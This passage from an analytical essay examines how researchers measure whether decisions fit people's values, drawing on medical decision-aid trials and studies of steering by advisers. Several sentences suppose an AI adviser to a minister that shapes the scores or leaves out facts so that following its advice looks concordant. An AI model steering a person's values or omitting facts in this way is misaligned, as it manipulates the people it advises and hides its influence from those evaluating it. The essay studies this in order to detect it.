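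The most common approach in their review, which 40 measures used, was to record a patient's goal and then ask how far she had achieved it. This is useful for judging care, because a dying man who wanted to be comfortable but was in pain has been let down, whoever made the decisions. But as a measure of decisions, it has the same problem described in the first section, because it will record a poor fit for a patient who chose well but was unlucky.

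Thirteen measures asked people to rate the fit without first recording any goals. This is like asking patients whether they feel informed. A satisfied patient may say her treatment respected her wishes when she no longer remembers them, and a persuaded patient may sincerely report that she had wanted the treatment all along. In 17 of the 67 measures, only a caregiver answered, so the rating also depended on the caregiver's guess about what the patient valued.

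Without a standard, researchers test a new measure by checking whether it agrees with something else that should accompany a good decision. The two surgical questionnaires gave different results on this test. In the knee study, patients whose treatment matched their goals were more confident in their decision (8.7 out of 10 against 8.0), and more of them said they would definitely make it again (68% against 52%). In the breast cancer study, matched and mismatched patients were about equally confident (9.1 in both groups), and the difference in how many would choose the same operation again was not statistically significant. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues suggest that nearly all the patients were so confident that a difference could not show.

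Even a clear result would provide only limited support, because patients won over by a persuasive surgeon can also feel confident and free of regret. In a better test, researchers would control the influences on people's choices. They could record people's values, steer half of them toward an option that suits those values poorly, and see which calculations detect the difference. A regression refitted to the steered group might well show improved concordance.

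The lack of a standard matters more for judging one person than for comparing groups. If researchers apply the same flawed measure to both arms of a trial, some of its errors will cancel out, but this doesn't happen for a single patient. Two reasonable methods can easily produce opposite results for her. Suppose the woman who gave 70 points to pain relief also rates her wish to avoid surgery at 9 out of 10, and then has the operation. The two-goal weighted sum classes her as a match because it leaves out her wish to avoid surgery. The regression gives that wish a lot of weight and may class her as a mismatch.

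Like this woman, a minister who decides once whether to close the schools has no group to average over. A researcher could fit a regression to a long series of the minister's past decisions, but if an AI had advised on all of them, the fitted weights might reflect the AI's influence rather than the minister's priorities. A direct match would show only that the minister chose what they had come to prefer. A weighted sum is more promising because it can use weights that the minister gave before hearing the advice. Somebody would still have to score how well each option protects lives and schooling, and if the AI supplied those scores, it would strongly influence whether following its own advice counted as a match.

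## What trials of decision aids have found

The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, pools the results of 209 randomized trials, with 107,698 participants facing 71 decisions. Each trial compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated topic or nothing.

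The table shows the main results. The figures for each group come from *Evidence Profile Q1*, the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO)'s summary of the review, with percentages calculated from its counts. The pooled effects don't exactly match the gaps between the groups because the review gives some trials more weight than others.

| | Usual care | Decision aid | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Trials |
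|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 58.6 | 70.9 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 |
| Accurate risk perception | 24% | 46% | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 28.8 | 19.9 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 |
| Clinician made the decision | 23% | 15% | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 |
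| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 28% | 45% | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |
| Regret, out of 100 | 15.6 | no clear difference | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 |

The evidence that decision aids increase knowledge is very solid, although people who used an aid still missed almost 30% of the points on knowledge tests. Some of the gain probably arises because researchers based the tests on the aid's own content. The effect on risk perception is more striking, as aids nearly doubled the share of people who could judge the odds correctly, from less than a quarter in usual care.

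According to RNAO, people with a decision aid were also more likely to report making the decision themselves (55%, compared with 45% in usual care). The share who reported deciding together with the clinician was 36% in both groups, even though the aids are meant to support shared decision-making.

The finding on regret is reassuring about harm, since making people think harder about a difficult choice could have left them unhappier with it.

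### Why the concordance result is the weakest

The review rates the certainty of every result in the table as high except the one for informed choices that fit a person's values, which it rates as moderate. A moderate rating means that the real effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Only 21 of the 209 trials, with about 9% of the participants, contributed to this result. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, the summary for general readers, gives this small share as the reason for the lower rating. RNAO adds that the results were lopsided, which suggests that researchers may have left some disappointing trials unpublished.

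The results also varied widely, and an estimated 92% of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance. The reviewers did not lower the rating for this, because most of the trials had results in the same direction. That is reasonable for judging whether aids help at all, but with so much variation, 1.75 is a poor guide to what any particular aid will achieve. Low-quality trials don't seem to have inflated the average, since it rose to 1.96 when the reviewers left out three trials at high risk of bias. The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* gave an estimate of 2.06, based on ten trials and with low certainty.

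A larger problem is how the trials measured success. Sepucha and colleagues warned in 2013 that composite scores such as the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice may reflect only gains in knowledge and clarity. They were commenting on an earlier edition of the review, in which six of the eight trials pooled for this outcome used a version of that measure.

The knee test shows how large this effect could be. With a pass mark of 68%, roughly 23% of the control group and 50% of the decision aid group counted as informed. Suppose that 90% of the patients in each group chose in line with their attitudes, as the women in the British blood disorder trial did, and that this had nothing to do with how much they knew. The share making an informed choice would then be:

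- control group: 0.23 × 0.90 = 21%
- decision aid group: 0.50 × 0.90 = 45%

The composite score more than doubles, although values and choices fit equally well in both groups. The pooled result is a smaller rise, from 28% to 45%, so better knowledge alone could in principle explain all of it.

The versions that measure clarity instead of fit have a similar weakness, because an aid that made people feel clearer about their values would raise the composite score even if nobody's choice changed. In the 2024 review, the average score for unclear values was 28.8 in usual care and 19.9 with an aid, on either side of the usual cut-off of 25.

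The composite is still useful. A patient who knows the facts and does what she wants is better off than one who does so in ignorance, and the review is good evidence that aids lead more patients to make informed choices that match their values. It is much weaker evidence that aids stop people from choosing against their values.

Trials that measure fit separately would settle the matter, but few exist and their results are modest. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that compared participants' final choices with their values. Choices were consistent with values for 94.2% of people with the aid and 92.7% of people without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values*, concluded that aids have a small positive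 effect on concordance, but that small samples and mixed measures limit the evidence. Witteman and colleagues pooled trials of values clarification methods and found a similarly small gain.

Readers also have little basis for judging the measures. Trenaman and colleagues found 12 concordance measures in 49 trials. The trial reports cited no earlier measure for seven of them and gave evidence of validity for only one of the 12. Trenaman and colleagues looked only at what each report stated, so some of the measures may have better support elsewhere, but a measure invented for a single trial is unlikely to have much.

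Some studies have the opposite problem and measure whether choices fit patients' values without measuring what patients know. Sprosen and colleagues cite two reviews of concordance research, in which 27% (2010) and 49% (2015) of the studies also assessed patients' knowledge.

### Heart failure patients considering a pump

One of the most informative trials of concordance involved an end-of-life decision about whether to get a left ventricular assist device, a mechanical pump that surgeons implant to help a failing heart. The pump is permanent for patients who can't have a transplant. It can prolong life, but complications are common and patients need someone to care for them at home.

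*Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* reports DECIDE-LVAD, a trial of 248 such patients at six American hospitals between 2015 and 2017. The hospitals began with their usual materials, which often included brochures and videos from the pump's manufacturers. They then switched, at four different times and in random order, to a 26-minute video and an eight-page pamphlet that the researchers developed. Staff also received two and a half hours of training. The researchers compared the 135 patients who enrolled before their hospital switched with the 113 who enrolled afterwards.

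The researchers measured values with one question, which asked patients to place themselves on a scale from 1 (do everything possible to live longer, even if that meant major surgery and dependence on a machine) to 10 (live out whatever time was left without either). They then calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between how much patients wanted to prolong life and whether they chose the pump.

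| | Usual materials | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average values score before any teaching | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Average values score at one month | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Wanted the pump, at one month | 92% | 61% |
| Correlation of values with the choice patients reported | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Received the pump within six months | 83% | 52% |
| Correlation of values with the treatment received | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The correlation between values and reported choices was much higher with the decision aid, and the difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45). It remained significant when the researchers left out any one hospital. Better memory for the facts doesn't seem to explain the difference. The decision aid group scored 70% on a knowledge test straight after the teaching and the control group scored 65%, but a month later the control group was slightly ahead.

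Part of the rise probably occurred because fewer patients in the decision aid group wanted the pump, since a rank correlation can't go very high when nearly everyone makes the same choice. By the formula in the previous section, the maximum is about 0.38 for the control group, where 92% wanted the pump, and 0.69 for the decision aid group, where 61% did. The control group therefore reached about 45% of its maximum and the decision aid group about 70%. These limits are rough, because the formula assumes that no two patients give the same answer on the values scale, and many did. The decision aid group still did better, but by less than the difference between the raw correlations of 0.17 and 0.48.

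The researchers used the values that patients reported at one month, after the teaching and after most had decided. A patient who has just agreed to a pump has a strong reason to say that she wants to do everything she can to live longer, especially when the question mentions surgery and a machine. Such answers would tend to raise the correlation in both groups, so they explain the difference only if this effect was stronger in the decision aid group. The researchers had asked the same question before the teaching, but they did not report how well those earlier answers predicted the choice.

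Average values changed very little from the earlier answers, rising by about 0.2 points in the control group and 0.35 in the decision aid group, so most of the gap between the groups at one month was there from the start. This is mildly reassuring, but an average can stay the same while individual patients' values change in opposite directions.

The improvement did not carry over to the treatment patients received. The researchers suggest that much of this was outside patients' control, since treatment also depended on things like medical eligibility and having a caregiver. Medical teams ruled out 24% of patients in the decision aid group, compared with 8% in the control group. If none of those patients received a pump, then 69% of the remaining patients in the decision aid group had one, compared with 91% in the control group. Eligibility therefore explains some, but not most, of the difference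 in implant rates.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the aid. Patients in the decision aid group were less sick. On a standard severity scale, 45% of them were in the milder categories, compared with 18% of the control group, and they were nearly twice as likely to enroll as outpatients. The random order also happened to give the hospital with the fewest implants the longest time with the aid and the hospital with the most implants the shortest. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, and implants fell at five of the six hospitals, but the trial can't show precisely how much of the fall was due to the aid. Many patients also missed the one-month survey (23% of the control group and 30% of the decision aid group), especially those without a pump.

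Almost none of this appeared in the decisional conflict scores. Before the teaching, patients averaged between 20 and 23 out of 100, already below the lower cut-off of 25, although they faced one of the hardest choices in medicine. As the researchers had predicted, the aid did not reduce conflict at one month.

### Danish patients with worn-out joints

A more recent trial tested an aid with patients much like the woman with the bad knee. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 surgeons at two Danish hospitals to use a decision aid or carry on as usual. The aid was a booklet with option cards, simple statistics and patients' stories. After three hours of training, surgeons went through it with patients during the consultation. The analysis covered 581 patients with severe arthritis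 of the hip or knee.

A week after the consultation, patients answered a Danish version of the hip and knee questionnaire. A patient counted as having made a good decision if she scored above 60% on five knowledge questions and her medical records six months later showed that she had received the treatment she said she preferred. By this standard, 43% of patients in the decision aid group and 44% in the usual care group made good decisions. Consultations with the aid took about four minutes longer.

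The aid evidently taught patients very little, since 58% of each group passed the knowledge test. This is what we would expect if composite scores mostly follow knowledge, though one trial can't establish that. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Danish patients usually try exercise and other treatments for a long time before they see a surgeon, so many arrive well informed and already decided. Surgeons in the usual care group also knew about the study and may have explained things more carefully than normal.

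The timing may have mattered too, because patients had no chance to think about the booklet before they talked to the surgeon. Knudsen (2026) analyzed 36 trials from the Cochrane review that measured communication, and found benefits whether patients used the aid beforehand or with the clinician. No trial compared the two directly. When patients used an aid beforehand, 69% discussed the decision with their clinician, compared with 50% in usual care.

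The two groups had identical scores but differed greatly in what patients wanted and what they got. A week after the consultation, 65% of the decision aid group preferred surgery, compared with 76% of the usual care group. Surgeons had scheduled operations for 65% of the decision aid group and 87% of the usual care group. By six months the gap in operations had narrowed to 79% against 88% and was no longer statistically significant. The table divides each group by what patients preferred and what they received.

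| Preference and treatment | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred surgery and had it | 60% | 72% |
| Preferred nonsurgical treatment and had that | 11% | 2% |
| Preferred surgery but did not have it | 5% | 5% |
| Preferred nonsurgical treatment but had surgery | 9% | 7% |
| Unsure, counted as a mismatch | 15% | 13% |

The first two rows add up to 71% and 74%, so by direct matching the aid made no difference. But among patients who preferred to avoid surgery, 11 of 20 (55%) in the decision aid group avoided it, compared with 2 of 9 (22%) in usual care. Most patients in usual care had surgery whatever they said they preferred, and the matching score was high because most of them wanted it.

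A rank correlation picks this up. For patients who stated a preference, Kendall's tau between preference and treatment can be worked out from the table:

- decision aid: (60 × 11 − 5 × 9) ÷ √(65 × 20 × 69 × 16) = 0.51
- usual care: (72 × 2 − 5 × 7) ÷ √(77 × 9 × 79 × 7) = 0.18

These figures are close to the 0.48 and 0.17 that made DECIDE-LVAD a success. However, the heart pump researchers correlated values with reported choices, not preferences with treatment, so the two trials did not measure the same thing. The Danish calculation also depends on very few people, because 2% of the usual care group is about six patients, and it ignores that each surgeon treated many patients. Still, a trial can show no effect under one scoring method and a large effect under another. Researchers should therefore choose their method before they see the data and publish the full table so that others can check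 the result.

Neither method can show why fewer patients in the decision aid group preferred surgery. The aid may have helped some patients realize that they didn't want an operation, or surgeons who had just been trained to discuss alternatives may have talked some of them out of it. Because the researchers recorded preferences a week after the consultation, the score would be the same either way. Patients' ratings of their goals in the questionnaire offer only a faint clue. Both groups rated relieving pain and not being limited at about 9.4 out of 10, and the decision aid group rated avoiding surgery slightly higher (3.7 against 3.1). The researchers did not use these ratings to calculate concordance.

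A third explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Surgeons enrolled their own patients and knew which group they were in, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that the surgeons may have been selective. Knee patients in the decision aid group rated their health at a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50 in usual care, so they may have needed an operation less. The report lists the difference in scheduled operations among the patients' starting characteristics, although the consultation could just as well have caused it. Pedersen and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, which seems right.

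### Other recent trials

Several other recent trials have found smaller effects than the pooled averages suggest. In *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice*, 150 patients were deciding about a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The median score on the Decisional Conflict Scale was 12.5 with the aid and 16.4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score in usual care was already so low that even an excellent aid could hardly have reduced it much. *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, a trial with 73 thyroid cancer patients, found the same average knowledge score with and without the aid.

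*Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* reports on a trial of an online aid for people in Hong Kong choosing between two forms of therapy for depression. Of those who used the aid, 94% said they knew the benefits and harms of each option, compared with 78% of the control group. They were also more likely to say they had enough support and advice. But they were not significantly more likely to feel clear about which benefits and risks mattered most to them, or to feel sure about the best choice. The aid seems to have made people feel better informed but did little to clarify their values.

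These trials are small and don't outweigh a review of 209 trials, but they suggest that an aid's benefit depends heavily on how good usual care already is and on whether patients have time to use the aid.

Dutch researchers have also tried recording what the doctor wants. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* describes a study of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer at ten hospitals, whose main outcome was the agreement among the physician's preference, the patient's preference and the final decision. The study was not a randomized trial, so it can't isolate the effect of the aid. But when a physician and a patient want different things, this record shows whose preference the decision followed. An ordinary concordance score can't show this because it omits the physician's preference. A score for a minister would have the same gap if it did not record what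 the AI had recommended.

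## How an adviser can change the values that are measured

Advice can change both a person's stated values and their choice. The two may then still match perfectly, and nobody could tell from a concordance score that the advice had made a difference.

In the weighted sum, the woman with the bad knee gave 70 points to pain relief and 30 to a short recovery. Surgery then totaled 6.5, and exercise and medicine totaled 5.5. Suppose an adviser talks to her at length about recovery, and afterwards she gives 40 points to relief and 60 to a short recovery. If the options still meet each goal as well as before, the totals become:

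- surgery: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0
- exercise and medicine: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.0

If she now chooses exercise, her choice matches her new values and conflicts with her old ones. The table compares this with the other possible effects of the advice.

| What the advice changes | Points for relief and recovery afterwards | Choice | Judged by new values | Judged by old values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
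| Nothing | 70 and 30 | Surgery | Match | Match |
| Only her choice | 70 and 30 | Exercise | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Only her values | 40 and 60 | Surgery | Mismatch | Match |
| Both | 40 and 60 | Exercise | Match | Mismatch |

A researcher who records only the values a decision-maker holds after the advice will notice an adviser who changes her values or her choice but not both, because the two will not match. An adviser who changes both gets the same result as one who changes neither. Comparing her choice with the values she held before the advice would reveal the difference, but it would also count against an adviser who had taught her something she needed to know.

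### Doctors who say what they prefer

Advisers can influence a patient just by saying which option they like. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 684 people a video of about four minutes in which an actor playing a doctor described two treatments. About half the viewers had cancer, kidney disease or a rheumatic disease. In some versions, the doctor added that he had very good experiences with one of the treatments. Viewers imagined being the patient and rated their preference from 0 to 10, where 0 meant the doctor's favorite. The average was 5.3 when he stated no preference and 4.7 when he did.

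The shift is small, but viewers' other answers gave no sign of it. Those who heard the doctor's preference felt they had about as much room to take part in the decision as the others did (5.0 against 5.1 out of 7), and their satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly either. People's estimates of how much a doctor's preference would influence them also did not predict which treatment they wanted. Pieterse and colleagues conclude that the doctor steered people whether or not they expected to be influenced. Confirming this would require comparing the size of the shift between people who expected a lot of influence and people who expected little, which the analysis did not do.

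The doctor also gave a reason for his preference, such as that one treatment was less of a hassle at home. Viewers who heard it had one more argument than the others, so some of the shift may have been ordinary learning. Even in a controlled experiment, it is hard to separate learning from the influence of the doctor's preference itself.

Doctors' recommendations can also override a preference patients already have. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites a study of men with prostate cancer in which the doctor's recommendation influenced the treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendations depended mainly on the men's age and tissue samples, not on their attitudes. A concordance score can detect this influence if someone wrote down the preference before the doctor spoke.

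Doctors may start steering patients before anyone has written anything down. *The views of women and their physicians on decision-making*, a study of treatment for urinary incontinence, found that the more doctors favored a treatment, the more they tried to steer patients toward it. The doctors asked which treatment women preferred but hardly ever asked why, mostly because women offered their reasons unprompted. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, doctors can also narrow the choice while listing the options, by ruling some out or arguing for one.

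The way a health service offers a test may also matter. Fewer pregnant women have screening for Down syndrome in the Netherlands than in other European countries. *Reasons for accepting or declining Down syndrome screening in Dutch prospective mothers* reports on focus groups with 46 women, held when insurance did not cover the test for women aged 35 and under. Young women who had declined screening felt that their midwife or doctor agreed with them, and the cost and the age rule reassured them. They also did not think Down syndrome was severe enough to justify ending a pregnancy, so their choice fit their stated values. Focus groups can't show whether these women would have felt differently if insurance had covered the test for everyone.

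### Wording and order

Advisers can also influence people by how they present the facts, without stating a preference. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports a study in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying, although each figure implies the other.

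The order of the facts can matter too. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues studied women at high risk of breast cancer who were considering tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent it. According to Bansback and colleagues, women who read about the risks first viewed the drug more favorably than women who read about the benefits first. Perhaps they remembered best what they had read last.

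These experiments recorded choices and opinions about treatments, so they don't prove that wording or order changes what people care about. But wording and order could easily affect the values patients record. A patient who has just read that 10 in 100 people die after an operation will probably give more points to avoiding the risk of death than one who has read that 90 in 100 survive, so her weights would shift in the same direction as her choice.

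A decision aid can solve much of the wording problem by giving both figures side by side. Order is harder to fix because something has to come first. Researchers can randomize the order so that its effects cancel out across a group, but each patient still reads the facts in only one order.

### Stories from other patients

*Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* (Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 13 studies that compared decision aids with and without patients' stories. In all 13, people's judgments or decisions differed between the two versions. When both versions contained the same facts, people scored equally well on knowledge, so a knowledge test would not have detected the stories' influence.

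In two of the studies, on screening for breast and bowel cancer, people who received the stories became more afraid of cancer, saw fewer obstacles to screening and were more interested in having it. Their concerns and intentions moved in the same direction, so a concordance score could have stayed the same or improved. It would be unfair to call this manipulation without looking further, because people who received stories with the facts also remembered more of the facts later.

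Stories about treatment can be more one-sided. Bekker and colleagues found that written stories tended to pull readers toward whatever the narrator had chosen. An experiment by Ubel suggests that choosing a representative mix of stories does little to solve this. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* gives the results for people choosing between two treatments for heart disease. Without stories, 58% chose bypass surgery, the more effective but riskier treatment. The figure fell to 37% when the stories were in proportion to the real results and to 34% when they were not.

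Diagrams may help more. In a later experiment on the same decision, stories had no significant effect when people also saw pictographs, which show how many people in a group each outcome affects. But in a study of kidney dialysis, a summary table did not cancel the effect of stories.

The type of story seems to matter too. *How narratives influence colorectal cancer screening decision making and uptake* distinguishes stories about how someone decided, or what a treatment was like, from stories about outcomes, which are more likely to persuade. *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making* tested stories that described how people had decided but not the outcomes, and found no significant effect on which treatment readers preferred. But *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, which pooled earlier trials, found that stories reduced the quality of decisions. Most of those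 trials did not report what kind of stories they used, so the two findings may be compatible.

### Options that nobody mentions

An adviser who leaves out an option can determine the result without changing anyone's values. Suppose a surgeon could replace only the worn part of the woman's knee, and this smaller operation scores 8 for pain relief and 6 for recovery. With her original weights, its total is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6, or 7.4, which beats the 6.5 for a full replacement. If nobody tells her or the researcher about the smaller operation, she will choose the full replacement, and her choice will count as a match. Recording her values before the advice doesn't prevent this, because the calculation ranks only the options on the list.

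*Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?* (Griffith, Fichter and colleagues, 2008) compared two versions of a 35-minute video. Only one version included short clips of two men, a doctor who had chosen screening for peace of mind and a researcher who had decided that the small benefit wasn't worth it. Afterwards, the 57 people who saw the clips and the 49 who did not were equally interested in screening and equally knowledgeable about it.

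The comparison is only weak evidence that leaving out an option does little harm. Both versions told viewers that they first had to decide whether to be screened at all, so the shorter version still included the option of not being screened and left out only a spokesman for it. Almost three-quarters of the viewers were already up to date with their screening. The researchers also assigned people to groups by sex and by which dates suited them, not at random.

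Viewers who saw the version without the clips rated it higher overall (3.8 against 3.5 out of 5) and found it clearer. On average, they thought the amount of information about the downsides of screening was about right, while those who had also heard from the man who declined wanted a little more. As in the school merger experiment, people who had heard less from one side did not feel anything was missing, so an adviser who aims for satisfied clients has a reason to leave things out.

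Few published decision aids leave out the option of doing nothing when it belongs there. Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar (2021) examined 471 aids in *'What happens if I do nothing?'* and found that 57% included the option. Most of the others had a good reason not to, for example because the choice was between two ways of giving birth, and only 15 should have included it. Another 77 aids mentioned the option but left out figures they could have given for its consequences, so readers could not compare it numerically with the treatment.

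### Liking what one has chosen

People's preferences can also shift without an adviser, because they tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, an effect psychologists call choice-induced preference change. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, and reduce the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

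In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this method can produce the same pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a lamp 6 each, although on most days she would give the toaster 7 and the lamp 5. She will probably choose the toaster, and her second ratings will probably be close to 7 and 5. The gap has grown by about two points only because her first ratings were imprecise.

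Later researchers controlled for this by having people rate everything twice before choosing in some trials. Imprecise ratings produce a false shift in these trials too, so if the shift is larger when people choose after the first rating but before the second, the extra part must come from choosing. *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change* used this design with pictures and found this larger shift. The effect therefore seems to be real, though smaller than Brehm's method suggested.

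Changing one's valuations while still deciding also isn't necessarily irrational. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* argues that people may do this because it helps them decide. In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, people rated options before and after choosing between them. The later ratings explained their choices better in seven of the eight statistical models the researchers tried. The researchers think that people had by then worked out more precisely what they wanted.

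Whichever explanation is correct, a researcher who asks about values after the choice will find higher concordance than one who asks before, even if people chose no better. The one-month values in the DECIDE-LVAD heart pump trial have this weakness.

How long the shift lasts is less clear. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments. In one, people's higher opinion of the books they had chosen lasted at least the half hour of the study. In the other, about jobs, the effect had disappeared after 90 minutes. We can't infer much about surgery from either result. A patient who can't get her old knee back presumably has a stronger and more lasting reason to think well of her decision than someone who picked a book.

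### When to record the values

This effect gives researchers a good reason to record values before the person decides. For example, the attitude questions in Marteau and colleagues' Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice should come before the screening test.

But values recorded before the decision may still come after the advice. Suppose a midwife recommends the test on Monday, a woman fills in the questionnaire on Tuesday, and she has the test on Wednesday. Having the test can't have affected her answers, but the midwife's recommendation could have. Only pre-advice values, which researchers record before the adviser has said anything about the decision, rule out both effects.

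| When researchers record values | What may already have influenced them |
|---|---|
| Before the advice | Earlier experience, family, advertising and previous advisers |
| After the advice, before the choice | All of these, and the advice |
| After the choice | All of these, the advice and the choice itself |
| After the outcome | All of these, the advice, the choice and how it turned out |

Even values measured before the advice reflect other influences. By the time the woman with the bad knee sees a surgeon, she has probably discussed her knee with her family doctor and with friends who have had the operation. The researcher's questions may also affect her answers, since people partly construct their preferences while answering. Her pre-advice values can show what changed after a particular adviser got involved, but not what she would want if nobody had ever influenced her.

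Sprosen and colleagues found that researchers measured informed choice and related concepts at points ranging from immediately after consent to more than a year later. Six of the 16 reviews they compared mention possible bias from the timing or format of the questions.

### Why values should sometimes change

Good advice should sometimes change people's values, since they may have formed their first ones without knowing the facts. A change from the values someone held before the advice is therefore not always damage. Elwyn and Miron-Shatz's argument for judging the decision process supports this, because someone who deliberates seriously may well end up with different priorities.

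Some apparent changes in values are changes in belief. Suppose the woman assumed she would recover from surgery in two weeks, and then learns that recovery usually takes three to nine months. She may double her points for a short recovery because she now has months at stake instead of two weeks, even though her dislike of being laid up hasn't changed. An analysis that separated values from beliefs would keep her weights the same and lower surgery's score for recovery, but patients don't necessarily separate the two when they divide up 100 points.

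Her weights may also change because she understands an outcome better. After talking to someone who has had the operation, she may realize how much she would hate needing help to wash and dress. She already knew she would need help, but she hadn't imagined what it would be like. If her weights move to 40 and 60 for this reason, her old weights are a poor standard for judging her choice.

Now suppose she talks instead to a nurse whose employer wants to cut spending on operations. The nurse picks three patients who recovered unusually slowly and describes each in detail. The woman's weights move to 40 and 60 again, she chooses exercise again, and every number in the calculation is the same as before. The same could happen to a minister whose AI adviser describes what school closures do to poor children. The minister may have good reason to give schooling more weight after hearing this, unless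 the AI left out equally important facts about the epidemic.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which changes in values are legitimate. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. By this standard, the values a patient held before the advice have no special authority. The weights the nurse produced would probably fail, because they might not survive meeting patients who recovered quickly. But somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant and how vividly to present them, which gives an adviser plenty of room to influence the result.

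Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A patient who faces a two-year wait for surgery may start to say that walking doesn't matter much to her. Her choice to manage with exercise then fits her values, but only because she has given up. One clue to such a change is that the old wish returns when the obstacle disappears. If the hospital offers her another patient's canceled appointment next week and she takes it at once, she had probably adjusted her stated values to the waiting list.

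In 1991, John Christman suggested another approach, asking whether the person would object to how she came to have a desire if she understood the process. This works well against the nurse, since the woman would probably be angry to learn how the nurse had selected the stories. It works less well against influence that people welcome. In the video experiment, 81% of viewers said they would appreciate a doctor's preference influencing their choice, at least to some extent. So did about half of those who expected little or no influence. People who generally approve of being influenced may still object to a particular case, but they would have to find out about it first.

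### Telling learning from steering

Recording values several times shows whether they changed and roughly when. With a control group, researchers can also separate the effect of advice from ordinary variation in people's answers. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, the Hong Kong trial of an aid for people with depression, found that people who used the aid came to see online therapy as less risky, compared with the control group. Their view of the risks of face-to-face therapy did not change significantly more than the control group's. This one-sided shift is a reason to check whether the aid favored online therapy. But we would also expect it from a fair aid if people had started out with exaggerated fears about online therapy, so repeated measurement alone can't show whether the aid was biased.

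Researchers could also ask people why their values changed. If the woman says that recovery takes up to nine months, someone can check this. If she can only say that the surgeon seemed very sure, that suggests deference. But people often don't know what influenced them, and a skilled adviser supplies good reasons along with the recommendation. The nurse's patients did recover slowly, so the woman could give an accurate reason for a change that rested on a misleading selection. A stated reason is therefore most useful as a lead to investigate.

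Balanced information prevents some steering and gives the investigator something to compare the advice with. But people disagree about what balance requires. Ghanouni and colleagues cite research in which some members of the public wanted to limit or omit information about the risks of screening, because it might put people off. Viewers also can't reliably judge whether information is balanced. Only 16% of viewers thought either version of the colon screening video was balanced, and they preferred the version that leaned further toward screening. A better check would be to show people the strongest case for the other side and see whether their values move back, as many opinions did in the school merger experiment.

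When advisers disclose their interests, people can better decide how much to trust them. If the woman knew that the nurse's employer wanted fewer operations, she could ask for a second opinion. But knowing about an adviser's preference doesn't necessarily keep it from influencing people. Viewers of the doctor's video noticed which treatment he favored, and their preferences shifted anyway. An adviser with nothing to gain can also be one-sided, like a surgeon who sincerely believes in surgery.

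These safeguards work better together than separately. If a patient's values changed after one-sided advice from someone with a financial interest, and changed back when she heard the other side, that is strong evidence of steering. If they changed after she learned an important fact from a balanced source, and stayed changed when she heard the opposing case, the change probably came from learning. Many real cases will fall between these two.

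A concordance score is calculated from one set of values and one choice. It doesn't include earlier values, the reasons for any change in them, the facts and options the adviser left out, or the adviser's interests, so researchers have to collect these separately. They can often reconstruct what the adviser said and who paid for the advice, but they can't record pre-advice values after the advice has begun.

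## What is known about AI advice, choices and stated values

Medical researchers test AI-based decision aids with the usual measures of decision quality, but rarely check whether the AI changed what patients say matters to them. Persuasion researchers ask people for their views before and after they talk to an AI, but rarely check whether those people understand the issue or choose well.

### A decision aid that predicts the results of surgery

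In an early trial, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) studied 129 patients at a Texas clinic who were much like the woman with the bad knee (*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*). All received the same educational material. The 69 in the AI group also rated their preferences and then received a personal report, in which a machine learning model estimated their chances of benefit and complications from a knee replacement. The surgeon went through the report with them.

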